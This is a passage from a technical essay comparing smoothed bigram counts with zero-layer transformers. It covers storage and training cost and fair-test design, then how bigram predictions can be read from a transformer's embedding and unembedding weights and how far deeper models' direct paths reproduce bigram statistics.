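Low-rank models have been less successful at improving on count-based models on large corpora unless combined with counts. *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* keeps the discounted counts, as Kneser–Ney does, and adds low-rank tables between them and the final fallback. Before factorising a table, the method raises each count to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of ½ turns a count of 9 into 3, and a power of 0 turns every positive count into 1. With a power of 0, the best rank-one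 approximation of the resulting table is the Kneser–Ney fallback list, so Kneser–Ney is a special case of the method.

The next table gives the held-out results. The baseline is a refined version of Kneser–Ney smoothing with several discounts, and the ranks range from 0.001% to 0.5% of the vocabulary size.

| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Context | Kneser–Ney | With low-rank tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
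| English news | 14 million | 18,000 | 2 words | 100.1 | 95.2 |
| Russian news | 3.5 million | 77,000 | 2 words | 260.2 | 239.0 |
| English, large | 837 million | 837,000 | 3 words | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Russian, large | 521 million | 1.3 million | 3 words | 289.6 | 264.6 |

These models use two or three words of context instead of one, so their results don't apply directly to bigrams. With one word of context, the improvement was small on the English news corpus, but on the Russian corpus it was about as large as with two words. The English corpus has a small vocabulary and plenty of text, so most of the common pairs already have reliable counts. Russian has many forms of each word, so more pairs lack reliable counts and can be estimated from similar words.

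All of these models factorise probabilities or counts, whereas a zero-layer transformer factorises logits. A low rank in one doesn't imply a low rank in the other, so a class model with 32 classes is not equivalent to a zero-layer transformer of width 32. The model in *A sparse plus low rank maximum entropy language model* (Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel, 2012) is closer to a zero-layer transformer, because its low-rank matrix contributes to log-probabilities. It also has a sparse matrix, whose entries are mostly zero. The low-rank matrix learns regularities and the sparse one learns exceptions, such as "san francisco". On conversational speech, the combination lowered perplexity by 2–5%. Handling exceptions separately makes sense because one-off pairs take up the most width for the least gain.

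### Artificial languages with known probabilities

On real text, nobody knows the true probabilities. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* by generating text from random probability tables. They then measured the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions over whole strings, which averaged about 40 symbols. Some tables had an independent distribution after each context, while others took their logits from a shared low-rank matrix.

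The bigram tables were so easy to learn that the experiment could not separate the methods. With at most 16 symbols and 50,000 training strings, each possible pair occurred thousands of times on average. Smoothed counts, a small neural network and transformers all had divergences so close to zero that sampling noise made some estimates negative.

The methods differed clearly with three or more symbols of context. An alphabet of 16 symbols has about a million contexts of five symbols, so each occurred about twice on average. The table gives the average divergences for this case, where lower is better.

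| Method | Independent distributions | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed counts | 50.4 | 3.1 |
| Small neural network | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 86.4 | 3.7 |

Smoothed counts did better when contexts had nothing in common, and the small neural network did better when contexts shared parameters. In a harder test with 256 symbols and 11 symbols of context, the network's divergence rose from 0.3 to 11.2 as the rank of the logits increased from 2 to 16, while the divergence of smoothed counts stayed between 79 and 95 with no clear trend. Real bigrams mix the two cases, because the same words follow different determiners, but the word that follows *Hong* follows almost nothing else.

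For bigrams, one of the other baselines is mathematically equivalent to a zero-layer transformer of unlimited width. It multiplies the one-hot vector of the previous symbol by a full matrix of logits and applies softmax. It can represent any bigram table that has no zeros, yet its average divergence was between 25 and 60 on the same tables that the other methods learned almost perfectly. A lack of capacity can't explain this, so the cause is probably how the researchers trained it, and the result isn't evidence against zero-layer transformers.

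### Storage, training and inspection

A zero-layer transformer with a vocabulary of V tokens and a width of d stores 2Vd numbers, however much text it trains on. A sparse table of counts stores two numbers for each distinct pair of adjacent tokens, the second token's ID and the pair's count. The table is therefore smaller when the text has fewer than Vd distinct pairs, which means that tokens have fewer than d different successors on average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, the two are the same size at 38.4 million distinct pairs.

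Saul and Pereira's 78 million words contained 25.4 million distinct sequences of three words. Almost every distinct pair begins at least one such sequence, so there can't have been many more than 25 million distinct pairs. For a corpus of that size, the counts would take less space than the two matrices. Counts from hundreds of billions of tokens would probably take more, although many of the extra pairs would be very rare.

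A good fallback can replace much of the stored table. When Saul and Pereira dropped the three-word sequences that occurred only once, the number to store fell from 25.4 million to 6.1 million. The perplexity of a standard smoothed model rose from 95.2 to 98.6, but that of a model that used their low-rank classes and pairs of words further apart as its fallback dropped slightly, from 79.8 to 78.3.

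Counting also takes much less computation than training. It needs only one pass through the text, and new text only adds to the existing counts. Kneser–Ney requires little more, since N(a) and M(b) come from the same table. If a zero-layer transformer is trained on exact counts, each step has to compute the logits of all 2.5 billion possible pairs, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. A class model needs only the observed pairs at each step. With 25 million observed pairs and 768 classes, computing the predictions takes about 20 billion multiplications, compared with 2 trillion for the zero-layer transformer.

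The softmax takes less computation once training is over. Neural language models usually have to compute every logit to find the probability of a single next token. A zero-layer transformer has only V = 50,000 possible contexts, so we can calculate the normaliser for each one once and store it. Finding the probability that one token follows another then takes 768 multiplications, whereas a table of counts needs only a few operations.

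Counts are easier to inspect than logits. A count of 827 for "i want" means that the text contains the phrase 827 times, and a search will find every instance. A logit in W_U W_E is meaningful only relative to the others in its column, and it depends on the training text for many other pairs as well as its own.

The classes of an aggregate model are somewhere in between. In Saul and Pereira's 32-class model, one class contains the number words from *twenty* to *ninety*, and another contains most of the days of the week along with *month*, *quarter* and *earlier*. But *San* is in a class with *but*, *called* and the start of a sentence, because 32 classes are too few to reserve one for the few words that follow *San*.

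### What a fair test needs

None of these studies compares W_U W_E with Kneser–Ney on natural text. Such a test would need the same tokenizer and corpus for both models, because perplexity depends heavily on how the text is prepared. For example, the low-rank ensemble had a perplexity of 95.2 on the English news corpus with two words of context. It should have done better with three, but it scored a worse 108.4 in a test that left out end-of-sentence markers to match the set-up of an earlier neural model.

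The corpus should have three parts, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final comparison. The parts shouldn't share sentences. When Peto removed test sentences that also occurred elsewhere in the data, the interpolated model's perplexity rose from 79.6 to 88.5.

The baseline should be a Kneser–Ney model with a tuned discount. Raw counts would lose automatically, and add-one smoothing is almost as easy to beat. Chen and Goodman found that badly chosen settings can make a smoothing method much worse. The same is true of the zero-layer transformer, so its weight penalty and stopping time need to be tuned separately at each width. Otherwise, a wide model might lose only because it trained for too long.

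The sweep of widths described earlier would also work for this comparison, with the held-out loss of Kneser–Ney plotted as a horizontal line. Reporting seen and unseen pairs separately would help, because a narrow model might do better than Kneser–Ney on unseen pairs but worse on seen ones. A third model could use the zero-layer transformer as the fallback for discounted counts, since low-rank models have been most successful in that role on large corpora.

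Which model predicts better may also depend on the amount of training text, so the test should cover several corpus sizes. Chen and Goodman found that corpus size affected even the ranking of count-based bigram methods. With little text, the zero-layer transformer has the advantage of sharing information between similar tokens. As the corpus grows, the counts become accurate and need less smoothing, but the error from a narrow width remains. If the width is fixed and too narrow for the true bigram table, smoothed counts should therefore eventually predict better, and the test would measure how much text that takes.

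## Can bigrams be read from the weights, and does this hold in deeper transformers?

A zero-layer transformer's predictions depend only on the product of its two matrices, W_U W_E, so we can read its bigram table from the weights without running it on any text. Deeper transformers also contain this product, but their layers help to predict bigrams too. In the trained models researchers have tested, the product alone matches bigram statistics poorly.

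### Reading one column at a time

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, W_U W_E has 2.5 billion entries, but we never need them all at once. To see what the model predicts after *the*, we multiply W_U by the column of W_E for *the*. At a width of 768, this takes 38.4 million multiplications and gives 50,000 logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

Many of the most probable next tokens are common everywhere. To see which tokens are especially likely after *the*, we can subtract the column's average from each logit, then subtract the log of that next token's overall frequency. This gives the model's estimate of the PMI, plus a constant shared by the whole column. The steps for the seven-token model are as follows.

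| Next token after *the* | Logit | After subtracting the average | After subtracting log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 3.63 | 5.50 |
| dog | 2.3 | 2.93 | 5.49 |
| mat | 2.3 | 2.93 | 5.49 |
| the | −3.0 | −2.37 | −0.91 |
| sat, on, full stop (each) | −3.0 | −2.37 | −0.50 |

The three nouns end up almost equal, because they have the same PMI with *the*.

Logits are harder to compare across columns because training leaves a free constant in each one. A search for the largest raw logits in the whole matrix could therefore return only entries from a column with a large constant. Subtracting each column's average removes the constant, but the average depends heavily on tokens that never follow the column's token, and those tokens' logits keep falling during training. If the four lowest logits after *the* fell from −3 to −10, the centred logit of *cat* would rise from 3.6 to 7.6, but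 its probability would rise only from 0.499 to 0.502.

Log-probabilities avoid this problem. To get them, we subtract the log of softmax's denominator, which is 3.69 for *the*, instead of the average. *Cat* then gets 3 − 3.69 + 1.87 = 1.18, which is its PMI and can be compared with values from other columns.

Sorting by PMI favours rare pairs. If two tokens each occur once in a million tokens of text, and those occurrences are adjacent, their PMI is about 13.8. The PMI of *Hong Kong* is about 11.5 if each half occurs once in 100,000 tokens and *Kong* follows *Hong* 97% of the time. A one-off typing error could therefore rank above *Hong Kong*. Multiplying each PMI by the pair's frequency reverses the order, because *Hong Kong* is almost ten times as frequent.

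These corrections need token frequencies, which normally come from the training text. Without the text, we can use the frequencies the model would produce. To find them, we start from any set of frequencies, use the predicted table to compute the frequencies one token later, and repeat until they stop changing.

### When a large entry means little

A large entry may be an interference weight, a by-product of fitting other pairs. The ranking of logits within a column still correctly describes what a zero-layer transformer predicts, but by-products are harder to spot in the list of associations. Suppose a token appears once in every 10 million tokens of text, and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000 after *the*. Its estimated PMI is 4.6, well above that of most nouns, although the model almost never predicts it. The model has had little training on such a rare token, so the association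 may be accidental. The simplest check is to count how often the pair occurs in the training text.

Turner and colleagues rank weights by "effectiveness", an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w from current token a to next token b in a zero-layer transformer, their formula becomes

½ P(a) w² Q(b | a) [1 − Q(b | a)]

With the centred logits above, the effectiveness is 0.51 for *cat* after *the* and 0.001 for *on* after *the*. The weight for *on* is about two thirds the size of the weight for *cat*, but it has much less effect because *on* is so improbable after *the*.

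The difference was even greater in their one-layer transformer. The median direct-path weight from the token "IN" was about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the highest. Sorting by effectiveness moved the largest weight, the harmful one to "utions", far down the list. It put "T" and "E" at the top, which often follow "IN" in capitalised text.

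### The direct path in a deeper transformer

In a transformer with layers, each position has a vector that starts as the current token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and W_U converts the total into logits. If we ignore normalisation, the logits are therefore a sum:

logits = W_U W_E t + W_U r₁ + W_U r₂ + …

Here r₁ is what the first layer adds at that position, r₂ is what the second adds, and so on. The first term, the direct path, contains only the current token, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it can affect only bigram predictions. Normalisation before the unembedding doesn't change this, but it rescales the whole sum, so the direct path can contribute more in one context than in another.

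The layers can also respond to the current token. An attention head can attend to it, and an MLP block can detect it and raise the logits of its usual successors. The loss depends only on the total logits, so training doesn't push the direct path alone towards the bigram log-probabilities. If the best logit for "Obama" after "Barack" is 7 and the layers supply 4, the direct path should supply 3.

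Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the direct path as a kind of "residual". They say it often seems to represent bigrams that more general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". This is plausible because "Barack" is enough to predict "Obama", whereas predicting what follows *the* requires grammar and earlier words, and so needs the layers anyway. But Elhage and colleagues don't report how many such pairs the direct path handles.

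The direct path may also use only a small part of the model's width. Elhage and colleagues found that in their wider models, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, and some dimensions were used by only one of the two matrices. A dimension contributes to W_U W_E only if both matrices use it. The remaining dimensions can carry information between layers, which a zero-layer transformer doesn't need to do.

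Elhage and colleagues measured how much each kind of path reduces the loss in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. They ran the model several times on the same text, recording every head's attention pattern in the first run and keeping those patterns fixed afterward. They then replaced every head's output with zeros, which left only the direct path. In later runs, they added back paths through one head, then through two heads in sequence. Paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly, so Elhage and colleagues recommend concentrating on the direct path and the individual heads.

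This procedure measures the direct path before adding any heads, so it gives the direct path full credit for any prediction that a head could also make. Removing the direct path from the complete model might raise the loss by a different amount.

Reading one path at a time can also mislead about the total. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but each of its three paths ranks a token other than "E" first. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path (which in this model also includes the token's position), "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" comes first in the total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

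### Testing the embeddings of trained models

Chang and Bergen tested whether the direct path of a trained transformer reproduces bigram predictions. They kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights and set all other weights to zero, which turns the model into a zero-layer transformer. They then measured the correlation between its loss and a bigram model's loss across tokens of English web text. A correlation of 1 would mean the two losses rise and fall together exactly.

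The table gives the correlations for three models. The third column of results is for the embedding and unembedding with a fitted matrix between them. The last column is for a "bigram subnetwork", a subset of the model's own weights, including some in its layers, that Chang and Bergen selected to imitate bigram predictions.

| Model | Full model | Embeddings only | With a fitted matrix | Bigram subnetwork |
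|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

With the embeddings only, the correlation was at most 0.68, so the direct path accounted for less than half of the variance in the bigram losses. Even this may overstate how well the direct path captures bigram statistics. A model that predicted every token from its overall frequency would have higher loss on rare words, as a bigram model usually does, so its losses would also correlate somewhat with the bigram losses. GPT-2's standard design ties the embedding and unembedding weights, which makes the direct path symmetric. If the retrained version also ties them, the 0.68 correlation can't reflect information about which of two tokens comes first.

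These results don't contradict the theory of the zero-layer transformer, in which W_U W_E approaches the bigram log-probabilities because nothing else contributes to the logits. In a deeper model, the embeddings must also supply information to the layers, and the layers can correct the direct path's errors. Setting the layers to zero removes those corrections. Elhage and colleagues expected that the direct path of a larger model would not match bigram statistics exactly.

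The correlations don't settle the claim about "Barack" and "Obama" either, because they average over all tokens. A direct path that handled only a few thousand exceptional pairs could have a low correlation and still be essential for those pairs. A more direct test would be to subtract W_U W_E t from the final logits, leave the layers unchanged, and see which pairs the model then predicts worse.

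### Where deeper models keep their bigrams

The fitted matrix L shows that the embeddings contain much more bigram information than can be read from their direct product. With L, the logits become W_U L W_E t, and multiplying L into W_U gives an ordinary zero-layer transformer of the same width. W_U and W_E have to use the same coordinates in a model trained without layers, because it has nothing between them to convert one set into another, as the layers of a deeper model can.

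For the smaller Pythia model, the fitted matrix raised the correlation only to 0.615. Width can't fully explain this, since GPT-2 small is also 768 wide and reached 0.921. Chang and Bergen fitted the matrix to reproduce the vectors that reach the unembedding, rather than the predictions themselves, so a different matrix might do better.

They found that the first MLP block contained the largest share of the bigram subnetworks' weights. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.959. Removing a bigram subnetwork from a full model greatly increased the loss, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

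Changes in the vectors also suggest that the first layer does much of the conversion. For each layer, Chang and Bergen fitted one matrix that maps the layer's output vectors back to the token embeddings and another that maps them to the vectors that reach the unembedding. They then measured how far each matrix rotates the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, and increased the rotation needed to get back to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees.

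However, both methods can find bigram predictions that the full model may never make. Chang and Bergen randomized the weights in every layer of the three models, kept the trained embeddings, and could still select subnetworks with correlations of 0.965 to 0.986. When the embeddings were random too, the correlations were only 0.759 to 0.896, so the trained embeddings matter. But a good subnetwork doesn't prove that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does.

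### Why attention is harder to read

Elhage and colleagues extend the reading method to one-layer models without MLP blocks. They multiply out each head's matrices to get tables of skip-trigrams, which are rules that predict the next token from the current token and an earlier one. These tables are harder to interpret than W_U W_E because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others.

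As a result, a one-layer transformer can learn rules that no sum of skip-trigrams can express. Suppose a text contains *red* or *blue*, then *left* or *right*, then a question mark. The answer is *yes* after *red left* and *blue right*, and *no* after *red right* and *blue left*. The two *yes* cases together contain each of the four words once, and so do the two *no* cases. If each word added a fixed amount to the logit of *yes* minus that of *no*, the sum of the four amounts would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

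Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first attends to *blue* if it is present and adds nothing to the logits. Otherwise it attends to *left* or *right* and adds the correct answer for *red*. The second does the same with the colours reversed. The effect of *left* therefore depends on which colour came before it. We can still describe this as skip-trigrams competing for attention, but we can't determine a skip-trigram's effect from its entry without knowing which others are present. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a head's attention depends on all the tokens available to it.

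None of this affects reading bigrams from W_U W_E, because the direct path doesn't use attention. Before any final normalisation, the direct path's contribution to the logits after "Barack" is the same in every text. The probability of "Obama" still depends on the rest of the model. Adding 3 to its logit multiplies its odds by about 20, which could raise its probability from 0.1% to 2% or from 50% to 95%.

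A list of only the entries that are effective on the training text could omit entries that matter in other kinds of text. In Turner and colleagues' model, for example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" could change the prediction in an unusual text where the other paths don't outweigh it. The filtered list would leave out this weight, although it appears in the full column of W_U W_E.
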